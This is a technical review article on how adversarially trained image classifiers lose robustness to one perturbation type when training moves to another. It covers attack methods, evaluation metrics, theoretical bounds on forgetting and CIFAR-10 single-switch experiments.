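# Catastrophic forgetting of robustness when adversarial training alternates between attack types

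## Adversarial training, attack types and how forgetting is measured

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail, paired with their correct labels, to help it resist such inputs. The resistance it gains is largely specific to the kind of alteration used, and it often falls if training later moves on to another kind. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which is also their term for any loss of an old skill while a neural network trains on a new one. A better order of training might avoid part of the loss, but the rest may come from a trade-off between resisting one kind of alteration and resisting the other, which no order of training would remove.

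### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a model to give a wrong answer. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

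The direction of each change came from the gradient of the model's loss, that is, from how fast the model's error grows as each input number rises. Goodfellow and his co-authors named the procedure the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss and $\varepsilon$ the size of the change. In their explanation, such tiny changes work because their effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

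### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

$S$ is the perturbation set (the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make), and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, given the current weights. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed change.

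For a deep network the inner problem is too hard to solve exactly, so trainers approximate it with an attack algorithm. FGSM takes a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and his co-authors used PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. With their settings, and pixel values running from 0 to 255, one training step goes like this:

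1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random starting point, with no value more than 8 from the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

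The trainer then computes attacks on the next batch against the new weights, so the training signal always comes from the current attack. If the trainer replaces $S$ with a different set, the objective no longer contains a term for the old set, and nothing in step 6 keeps the weights in a region where the old attack fails.

FGSM and PGD can both search the same perturbation set, so swapping one for the other changes the attack algorithm but not the attack type. The choice of algorithm still matters, because a model trained only against FGSM can abruptly lose its robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

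### Five perturbation sets

Most CIFAR-10 experiments use three sets of allowed changes, which differ in how they measure the changes to an image's 3,072 numbers (from here on, scaled from 0 to 1). The ℓ∞ set lets the attacker change every number by up to a fixed limit, usually 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 set limits the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, usually to 0.5. The ℓ1 set limits the sum of the absolute changes, usually to 12. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, use these limits and note that none of the three sets contains another.

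The three limits allow very different changes. Shifting every number by the full ℓ∞ limit produces a change with an ℓ1 size of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 limit, and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. An ℓ1 attacker can use the whole ℓ1 limit to turn four pixels from black to white, which moves each of their twelve numbers (three colours per pixel) about 32 times as far as the ℓ∞ limit permits. Roughly, an ℓ∞ attack looks like faint grain over the whole picture, and an ℓ1 attack looks like a few strong specks. The ℓ2 limit lies in between, allowing a shift of about 2.3/255 in every number or half the full range in a single one.

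Two other attack types do not fit this scheme. StAdv, introduced by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moves pixels instead of changing their colours directly. Each pixel in the altered image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original, interpolated from the four nearest pixels. A penalty on neighbouring pixels that move differently keeps the distortion smooth. An ℓp limit is unsuitable for this attack because shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks harmless but produces a large ℓp distance. In a test with human viewers, participants chose the StAdv image over the original as more realistic in 47% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

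ReColor (ReColorAdv in full) changes an image's colours by applying one function to every pixel. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) design this function so that pixels of the same colour change identically and similar colours change similarly. Because such a uniform shift is hard to notice, the attack can make larger changes than an ℓ∞ attack. Laidlaw and Feizi limit the change to 0.06 along each axis of a colour space built to match human perception. Later experiments on forgetting keep that limit and usually set the limit for StAdv at 0.05.

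### Why robustness does not carry over

A model can satisfy the min-max objective for one set of perturbations and still change its prediction under a perturbation just outside that set. Laidlaw and Feizi trained the same small network against one attack type at a time and tested each version against all three. The figures are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that each version classified correctly under attack.

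| Trained against | Tested on ℓ∞ | Tested on StAdv | Tested on ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 30.6 | 16.0 | 50.6 |
| StAdv | 0.5 | 26.2 | 8.0 |
| ReColor | 5.7 | 3.6 | 45.8 |

StAdv training gave almost no protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Laidlaw and Feizi think this is probably because ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves features across pixels. That fits the StAdv result but cannot fully explain the others, because robustness transfers mostly from ℓ∞ to ReColor. The ℓ∞-trained network did better against ReColor attacks than the ReColor-trained network, but ReColor training gave only 5.7% against ℓ∞ attacks.

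Larger networks show the same gaps. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), an ℓ2-trained model classified 69.7% of images correctly under ℓ2 attack and 2.1% under StAdv. Robustness transfers unevenly even among the ℓp types. In Croce and Hein's 2022 experiments, an ℓ∞-trained network reached 48.1% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 59.7% against ℓ2, but 6.3% against ℓ1. The ℓ2 figure is higher than the ℓ∞ figure because an ℓ2 change of size 0.5 is a comparatively mild attack, so raw accuracies under different attack types are not directly comparable.

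### Robust, average and union accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. For several attacks, average accuracy is the mean of the robust accuracies. Union accuracy, which can be much lower, is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

A model tested on ten images might be fooled by the ℓ∞ attack on images 1, 2 and 3, by the ℓ2 attack on 4, 5 and 6, and by the ℓ1 attack on 7, 8 and 9. Its robust accuracy is 70% against each attack, so its average accuracy is also 70%. But its union accuracy is only 10%, because it resists all three attacks only on image 10. An attacker who can choose the method for each image would fool it on the other nine. If all three attacks had fooled the model on the same three images, union accuracy would also have been 70%.

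Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest robust accuracy against any single attack on the list. For the ℓ∞-trained network just mentioned, average accuracy over the three ℓp types is 38.0%, while union accuracy is 6.3%. This equals its accuracy against ℓ1, so the network also classified every image it got right under the ℓ1 attack correctly under the other two. Union accuracy also depends heavily on which attacks are on the list. The ℓ2-trained model of Dai and colleagues has a union accuracy of 69.7% when the list contains only ℓ2, and 1.2% when StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor are added. A fall in union accuracy after a new attack is added is therefore not evidence of forgetting, because it can happen without any change to the weights.

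### Forgetting and its three controls

Forgetting is a difference between two measurements of the same quantity. Let $R_A(\theta)$ be a model's robust accuracy against an earlier attack $A$, with weights $\theta_1$ before training on a later attack $B$ and $\theta_2$ afterwards:

$$\text{forgetting of } A = R_A(\theta_1) - R_A(\theta_2)$$

It is hard to infer the cause from the number alone, but figures from Croce and Hein help analyze one case. They took a network trained against ℓ1 and trained it for three more epochs (passes through the training data) against ℓ∞ alone. They also trained networks of the same design from scratch, some against ℓ∞ only and others jointly against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. For each image, the joint training used whichever attack raised the loss most.

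| Training | Accuracy on ℓ∞ (%) | Accuracy on ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 only | 22.0 | 60.3 |
| ℓ1, then three epochs of ℓ∞ | 44.2 | 25.4 |
| ℓ∞ only | 48.1 | 6.3 |
| joint | 45.7 | 48.6 |

Forgetting of ℓ1 is 60.3 − 25.4, or 34.9 points. The first control is the ℓ∞-only network, which was trained only on the later attack. Its 6.3% accuracy against ℓ1 is the expected accuracy without an ℓ1 phase. Since 25.4% is well above that, some of the robustness from the ℓ1 phase remained. Without this control, a model that switched from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and ended at 60% against ℓ2 might seem to have kept much of its earlier robustness, even though ℓ∞ training alone produces 59.7%.

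Joint training is the second control, and it separates forgetting that a better schedule would avoid from a trade-off between resisting the two attacks. The joint network is slightly better than the switched one against ℓ∞ and still reaches 48.6% against ℓ1. So about 12 of the 35 points lost seem to come from having to resist ℓ∞ as well, and the other 23 from dropping ℓ1 from the training. This split is approximate because the networks come from separate runs. The 12 points are also only an estimated upper bound on the trade-off, since a better joint method would shrink them.

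The third control is that the tester has to recompute the attacks against the new weights after every update, because an adversarial example is tailored to the model it was made for. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack computed on the network itself. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on ordinary images, close to its 87.3% on unaltered images. If a tester stored attacked images before a switch and reused them afterwards, the model could appear to have kept its robustness merely because its weights had changed.

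### AutoAttack

Recomputing an attack helps only if the attack is strong. In their 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples computed on their adversarially trained network with FGSM, a single-step attack, fooled it 17.9% of the time, while examples computed on a version trained without adversarial examples fooled it 19.6% of the time. A complete search of the perturbation set would have succeeded at least 19.6% of the time, so FGSM missed some perturbations that fool the network.

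PGD also misses some adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures in part to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss function. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. On one published defence, dividing the model's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, let PGD find many more adversarial examples.

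Their remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard strong test. It combines four attack algorithms with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all of them:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far
- the same algorithm with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the output scores
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision
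- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and works by trying changes and observing the outputs

In all but two cases, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported when run on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 models the gap exceeded ten points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it and covered more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

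AutoAttack originally covered ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and its developers later extended it to ℓ1. It does not cover StAdv or ReColor, so Dai and colleagues use a 20-step search for those two. Robust accuracies for these types are therefore more likely to be too high. This affects measured forgetting less if the search is equally weak before and after the switch, because a constant error cancels in the subtraction, while an error that changes with the weights does not.

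### How fast the attacks alternate

Training can alternate between attack types at different speeds. In the slowest version, training stays with one attack for a long phase and then moves to the next, as in the ℓ1-to-ℓ∞ case above. This is the natural setting when a new attack appears after a model is already in use. Dai and colleagues study it as continual adaptive robustness, where the goal is roughly to adapt quickly to each new attack while staying robust to the known ones. A faster version changes the attack after every epoch. The fastest changes it with every batch, for instance by drawing one of the three ℓp types at random.

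An attack is absent for orders of magnitude longer when training alternates in phases of several epochs than when each batch's attack is drawn at random. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 128 takes 391 weight updates, and a three-epoch phase takes nearly 1,200 with no examples of the earlier attack. With random draws among three types, a given attack returns every three batches on average, so later batches can soon repair any robustness lost in between.

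With long phases, researchers can save the model at each switch and measure forgetting directly. With batch switching, they usually report only the finished model, so readers must infer any forgetting between batches by comparing that model with a jointly trained one. A large loss of robustness after a long phase is therefore weak evidence that rapid switching would cause the same loss. Nor does a good final score from rapid switching show that long phases are safe.

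## Mathematical analysis: why training on a second attack can undo the first

A model with a single weight is enough to show forgetting and the trade-off separately, and to calculate the size of each.

### Two losses and one weight

This illustration uses a hypothetical model with one weight, θ. Its loss under attack A is ½θ², which is zero at θ = 0, and its loss under attack B is ½(θ − 1)², which is zero at θ = 1. The trainer takes n gradient steps on A, then n on B, then returns to A, always with a step size of 0.1.

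Each step on A multiplies θ by 0.9, because the gradient of ½θ² is θ. Each step on B multiplies the distance 1 − θ by 0.9. A phase of n steps therefore shrinks the distance to the current target by a factor of r = 0.9ⁿ. After enough phases the weight settles into a steady cycle, with the value a at the end of every A phase and b at the end of every B phase:

$$a = r\,b, \qquad 1-b = r\,(1-a)$$

Solving these equations gives b = 1/(1 + r) and a = r/(1 + r). The loss under A at the end of a B phase is then

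$$\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 = \frac{1}{2(1+r)^2}$$

| Steps per phase | Weight after a B phase | Loss under A after a B phase | Excess over the best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.629 | 0.198 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.139 | 0.014 |
| best compromise | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0 |

The best compromise, θ = ½, minimizes the sum of the two losses. The loss under A is then 0.125, a trade-off that no schedule treating the attacks equally can remove. Any loss under A above 0.125 is forgetting that a better schedule would avoid. This excess is about three times the trade-off with 50-step phases and nearly zero with one-step phases.

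The change in loss over a phase can be a poor guide to either quantity. With one-step phases, the loss under A varies only between 0.112 and 0.139. A tester who measured only this change of 0.026 would find almost no forgetting, even though the loss never gets close to zero, the value that training on A alone would reach.

A smaller step size also reduces the excess. Fifty steps of size 0.01 leave a loss of 0.194 under A, about the same as five steps of size 0.1, because the weight moves about as far. Doubling the distance between the two targets would make every loss in the table four times as large. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) derives general upper bounds on forgetting that also depend on the squared distance between two tasks' best weights, as well as on the order of the tasks and the amount of data in each.

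### When gradients conflict

A real network has millions of weights, but the effect of one small update is still easy to calculate. Let $L_A(\theta)$ be the robust loss under attack A, the quantity that adversarial training against A minimizes. A training step on attack B, with step size η, moves the weights to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L_B(\theta)$. To first order, the robust loss under A becomes

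$$L_A(\theta') \approx L_A(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_A(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_B(\theta)$$

A sufficiently small step on B therefore raises the loss under A if the two gradients have a negative inner product, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart. In the one-weight example, the inner product is θ(θ − 1), which is negative only between 0 and 1. A model that starts at θ = 3 improves against both attacks, whichever one it trains on, until θ is between the two targets. The gradients may therefore not conflict until later in training.

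If training on A ends at a minimum of $L_A$, the gradient of $L_A$ is zero there, so a small first step on B does not change $L_A$ to first order. The increase comes from curvature and at first grows with the square of the distance moved. In the example, starting from θ = 0, one step on B raises the loss under A from 0 to 0.005, but ten steps raise it to 0.212, about 42 times as much. A short phase of training on a new attack may therefore do little damage even when a long one does severe damage.

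When joint training reaches a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the loss under A and B add up to zero, so they are either both zero or exactly opposite. If they are opposite, any small enough gradient step on B alone raises the loss under A. Joint training therefore offers no lasting protection if the trainer then drops one of the attacks.

Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) prove a related result in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* for linear classifiers trained on several tasks in a repeating cycle, with a fixed number of gradient steps on each. They measure how much the loss on each task rises between the end of training on that task and the end of the cycle. Their upper bound on the average rise is proportional to the total size of the negative inner products between inputs from different tasks. If none of these inner products is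 negative, training on later tasks cannot raise the average loss on earlier ones.

The researchers also ran an example with six points in the plane, all with the same label. Two of the points, (1, 2) and (1, −2), have an inner product of −3, so a step that helps one can hurt the other. When the researchers put conflicting points in different tasks, forgetting was positive in every cycle and shrank towards zero. With a more even division, forgetting was negative, because training on one task improved the other. The six points have the same joint solution in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the schedule groups them.

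### A limit on how far the weights may drift

An inner product describes only an infinitely small step. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask how far the weights can move during training on B before the average robust loss might rise. They use the answer to motivate a method that picks one attack per batch with a bandit algorithm, which balances choices that have worked well against ones it has rarely tried.

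Let $L_{avg} = \frac{1}{2}(L_A + L_B)$, let $\theta_1$ be the weights after training on A, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the drift, the change that training on B makes to them. A second-order expansion around $\theta_1$ gives

$$\Delta L_{avg} \approx \nabla L_{avg}\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss, the matrix of its second derivatives. Wang and his co-authors assume that the drift is one small step directly against the gradient of $L_B$. If ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the average loss, the linear term equals $-\|\nabla L_{avg}\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi$. The curvature term is at most $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2$, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the steepest curvature in any direction. The sum of the two is negative if

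$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla L_{avg}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}, \qquad \psi < 90^\circ$$

The permitted drift is small if the gradients are poorly aligned or the loss is sharply curved.

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient is (1, 0) for attack A and (−0.5, 1) for attack B, and λ = 10. The average gradient is (0.25, 0.5), which has length 0.559 and makes an angle of about 53 degrees with B's gradient, so the cosine is 0.6. The limit on drift is therefore 2 × 0.559 × 0.6 / 10, or about 0.067. A step of size η = 0.01 on B moves the weights by 0.011, well within the limit.

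But the same step makes the model worse against A. It changes the weights by (0.005, −0.01), which to first order raises the loss under A by 0.005 and lowers the loss under B by 0.0125, so the average falls by 0.00375. The bound covers only this average, which can fall even when the loss under the old attack rises, as long as the loss under the new attack falls by more.

The one-weight example is more extreme. At θ = 0 the average loss has a gradient of −½ and a curvature of 1, so the permitted drift is 1. The weight can move almost all the way to B's target within this limit, while the loss under A rises from 0 to nearly 0.5. The average loss is 0.25 at both θ = 0 and B's target, and lower everywhere in between.

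The same derivation with $L_A$ in place of $L_{avg}$ gives a condition that would protect robustness to the old attack, A. The maximum drift it permits is proportional to the length of the gradient of $L_A$, which is close to zero after thorough training on A. The condition then permits almost no drift, so the trainer needs another way to keep the loss under A low, such as further training on A.

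Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one attack after another fails mainly because the parameters drift. Their bound is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. As they point out, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the average loss may keep falling beyond the limit. The derivation also drops third-order terms and covers only one small step, while a real training phase takes many steps in changing directions.

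### Attacks that no classifier can resist together

Staying within a drift limit cannot help if no weights resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, construct a case where they prove that no such weights exist. For two-class problems, they call two attack types mutually exclusive if every classifier's error, averaged over both attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than guessing.

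Each input in their data model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, $x_0$, equals y with probability $p_0$ and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but many of them together can predict it well. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each feature has a mean of ±0.02. Their sum has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

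The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.04, which is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so that all of them point to the wrong label. The strong feature barely changes. The ℓ1 attacker has a total budget of 2, which is just enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 or back. Using the same budget on the weak features would change their sum by at most 2, which is tiny compared with 200.

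A classifier can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attack by using only the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attack by using only the weak ones. The table shows why no combination of the features resists both.

| True label | Attack | Label suggested by the strong feature | Label suggested by the weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 |

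A +1 input that the ℓ∞ attacker has changed follows the same distribution as a −1 input that the ℓ1 attacker has changed, so any prediction that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the labels reversed.

Let u be the probability that a classifier outputs +1 when the strong feature suggests +1 and the weak features suggest −1, and let v be the probability that it outputs +1 in the opposite case. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

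$$\text{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + u - v), \qquad \text{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + v - u)$$

A classifier's accuracies against these two attacks always add up to 1, so one with 95% accuracy against this ℓ∞ attack has 5% against this ℓ1 attack. Attackers who search their whole perturbation sets do at least as well, so the average accuracy is at most 50%.

The proof covers every possible classifier, however it was trained, including by joint training or replay. If training switched from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ attacks on this distribution, the model would have to rely on the strong feature instead of the weak ones, and all of the resulting loss of ℓ1 robustness would be unavoidable.

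Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or translations of an image. The features form a grid, and the spatial attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, hiding it among the weak ones. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. The error averaged over the two attacks is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N, so when N is large, robustness to one attack nearly rules out robustness to the other. The theorem does not cover StAdv, which also moves features around but uses smooth local distortions.

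Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data such as photographs. A photograph's class rarely depends on one number that an ℓ1 attacker can overwrite. Croce and Hein's joint network on CIFAR-10 was also far more accurate under both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so a network can have some robustness to both on this dataset at the usual perturbation limits. The theorem shows that a complete trade-off is possible, but only experiments can measure its size on real images.

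### How far each attack moves the model's outputs

The trade-off might be milder for a model whose outputs hardly move under either attack. Dai and colleagues make this idea precise with a bound in terms of logits, the scores that a network assigns to the classes before it converts them into probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the vector of logits for an image $x$, and let $d_A(x)$ be the greatest distance that attack A can move it:

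$$d_A(x) = \max_{x' \in C_A(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2$$

where $C_A(x)$ is the set of altered images that A allows. Define $d_B(x)$ in the same way. For n independently drawn images, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$|L_A(h) - L_B(h)| \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(d_A(x_i) + d_B(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits move, and $M_2$ is the largest value the loss can take.

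The main step is the triangle inequality. On any one image, the logits under attack A are at most $d_A$ from the unattacked logits, and those under attack B are at most $d_B$ from them. The two sets of attacked logits are then at most $d_A + d_B$ apart, so their losses differ by at most $M_1$ times that distance. The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating an average from n images. With 10,000 images, ρ = 0.05 and $M_2$ = 1, this term is only about 0.014.

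The first term can be much larger. For cross-entropy, $M_1$ is √2. If attack A moved the logits by 0.5 on average and attack B by 1.5, the bound would allow a gap of 2.8, which is more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing evenly among ten classes. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that cross-entropy is unbounded, and point out that the quantity of interest, the share of images misclassified, is bounded. But that share does not meet the other condition, because the error on an image jumps from 0 to 1 when its logits cross a decision boundary. The bound therefore does not directly limit differences in robust accuracy.

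The bound is informative only when the loss under one of the attacks is also low, because a small gap alone does not mean that a model is robust. For example, a network that gave the same output for every image would be useless, even though it would have zero distances and identical losses under both attacks.

The bound's largest omission, as an account of forgetting, is that it compares losses on a single model $h$ and not how the loss under one attack changes between $h_1$, the model before fine-tuning, and $h_2$, the model after it. Applying the bound to $h_2$ gives an indirect guarantee. If fine-tuning on B achieves a low loss under B, and neither attack can move the logits of $h_2$ far, then the loss under A must be low as well. But training only on B controls only how far B moves the logits, so the distance under A can grow during fine-tuning without contradicting the theorem. Dai and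 colleagues use the result to motivate a regularizer that penalizes how far an attack moves the logits during training. The regularizer's value has to be tested in experiments with sequences of attacks.

### What happens when the attacks repeat

Returning to the old attack can also limit the damage, and mathematicians have studied repeated tasks in detail for linear models. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a linear model trained on T regression tasks in turn. The model has more weights than each task needs, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the task perfectly. The model trains on each task until its error is zero, then moves to the next without access to the earlier data. Forgetting is the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

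Their central assumption is that at least one setting of the weights, $w^*$, solves every task. Training on a task to convergence moves the weights to the nearest point that solves it, which is a geometric projection. Since $w^*$ solves that task too, the projection can never take the weights further from $w^*$. For two tasks with a single angle φ between their solution sets, forgetting after k phases (k/2 full cycles) is at most

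$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\cos^2\varphi)^{k-1}\,(1-\cos^2\varphi)$$

At 45 degrees, forgetting is 0.125 after one cycle and 0.0005 after five. At 10 degrees, it starts lower, at 0.015, but is still 0.011 after five cycles because each projection makes little progress. Similar tasks therefore cause less forgetting than dissimilar ones at first, but more after many repetitions. Even at the worst angle, forgetting after k phases is only about 1/(2e(k − 1)), or 0.02 for k = 10.

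This result depends on repeating the tasks. Evron and his co-authors also construct sequences in which the model is trained on each task only once and ends with forgetting close to 1, even though a single setting of the weights could solve every task. A model trained on a series of new attacks, without returning to the old ones, would be closer to this case.

With T tasks in a fixed cycle, where T is at least three, their bound on forgetting after k training phases is T²/√k, or tighter when there are few dimensions. For three tasks, T²/√k falls below 0.1 only after 8,100 phases. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting* (Swartworth, Needell and colleagues, 2023) improved this to order T²/m after m repetitions of each task, for any number of dimensions. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) gives a bound of 2T²/√k for classification, again assuming that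 one model can solve every task.

Random order removes the dependence on T. Evron and co-authors show that expected forgetting under random order falls in proportion to 1/k, but their bound grows with the number of dimensions. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) obtains the same rate, but its bound depends on the size of the inputs and of the shared solution rather than on the number of dimensions.

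Several of these assumptions fail when adversarial training alternates between attack types:

- **A shared solution.** The mutually exclusive attacks have none. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy that joint training gives up against each attack also suggests a conflict. A large enough network might still fit every attacked training image, so the assumption could hold on the training set and fail on new images.
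- **Fixed data.** Each regression task has the same inputs every time it returns. In adversarial training, the attacker recomputes the altered images against the current weights.
- **A linear model with squared error.** The projection argument depends on both, and image classifiers have neither.
- **Training to convergence.** A phase of a few epochs stops well before that. This can actually reduce forgetting, because the weights have less time to drift.

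The most important factor is whether the two attacks share a solution. In the one-weight example they do not, so training to convergence in each phase would move θ back and forth between 0 and 1 forever, and the loss under A would be 0.5 after every B phase.

Other work avoids this assumption by limiting how far each phase can move the weights. Cai and Diakonikolas (2024), in *Last Iterate Convergence of Incremental Methods and Applications in Continual Learning*, study tasks that may have no common solution. They define excess forgetting as the final average loss minus the lowest achievable average loss. This is the same separation as in the table for the one-weight example, applied to the average over tasks. For convex (roughly bowl-shaped) losses, they prove that the excess can become as small as desired with enough cycles and suitably small steps. For linear classification when no classifier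 solves all the tasks, Jung and his co-authors likewise find that the weights approach the joint optimum if the step size shrinks as the planned number of cycles grows.

Cai and Diakonikolas also analyze a version in which each phase minimizes the current loss plus a penalty on the squared distance from the previous weights. A stronger penalty reduces forgetting of earlier tasks, but the model learns the current task more slowly and fits it less closely.

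Their analysis covers adversarial training of a linear classifier with logistic loss, even though the attacked images keep changing, because the loss is convex in the weights for any fixed perturbation and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. Alternating between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks could therefore bring such a classifier close to the best average loss, provided each phase moves the weights only a little. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, whose losses are not convex. Training a deep network on attack B may move it into a region from which further training on attack A leads to a different and worse solution than before.

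## Single-switch experiments: retraining a robust model against a different attack type

The simplest way to test how much robustness a deep network loses when its training changes attack type is to take a network that already resists one type, train it briefly against another, and measure its accuracy under both before and after. Croce and Hein did this in 2022 for the three ℓp types, and they knew of no earlier attempt to turn a network robust to one of them into a network robust to another. One epoch of adversarial training on their largest network took nearly three hours, so they wanted to know whether a few epochs could replace a full training run. They weren't looking for forgetting, but their results also show what happened to the old robustness.

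### Three epochs on a new attack

The main experiment used a WideResNet-70-16, a very large image classifier that other researchers had trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and extra images. Croce and Hein trained it for three more epochs against ℓ1 attacks alone, using ten attack steps per batch. They cut the learning rate tenfold after each epoch, so most of the change in the weights probably happened in the first. Half of every batch came from the extra images, so the three epochs took about 2,300 weight updates. They did the same with ℓ2 attacks, then repeated the process with a second WideResNet-70-16 originally trained against ℓ2 attacks. They tested the models with the two strongest gradient-based parts of AutoAttack.

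| Training | Unaltered images (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| ℓ∞, then ℓ1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| ℓ∞, then ℓ2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
| ℓ2 only | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| ℓ2, then ℓ∞ | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| ℓ2, then ℓ1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |

The switch from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 raised ℓ1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%. This was 9.9 points above the best published figure at the time, although that figure came from a smaller network trained without extra data. ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%, which is 31.7 points of forgetting. A general decline in the network cannot explain this, because accuracy on unaltered images went up. Before the switch, the ℓ∞ attack failed on 72% of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, compared with 37% afterwards.

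Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that an ℓ∞-trained network lost substantial ℓ∞ robustness after only one epoch of training on ℓ1 adversarial examples. They measured this on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the loss is more than a failure to generalize to new images.

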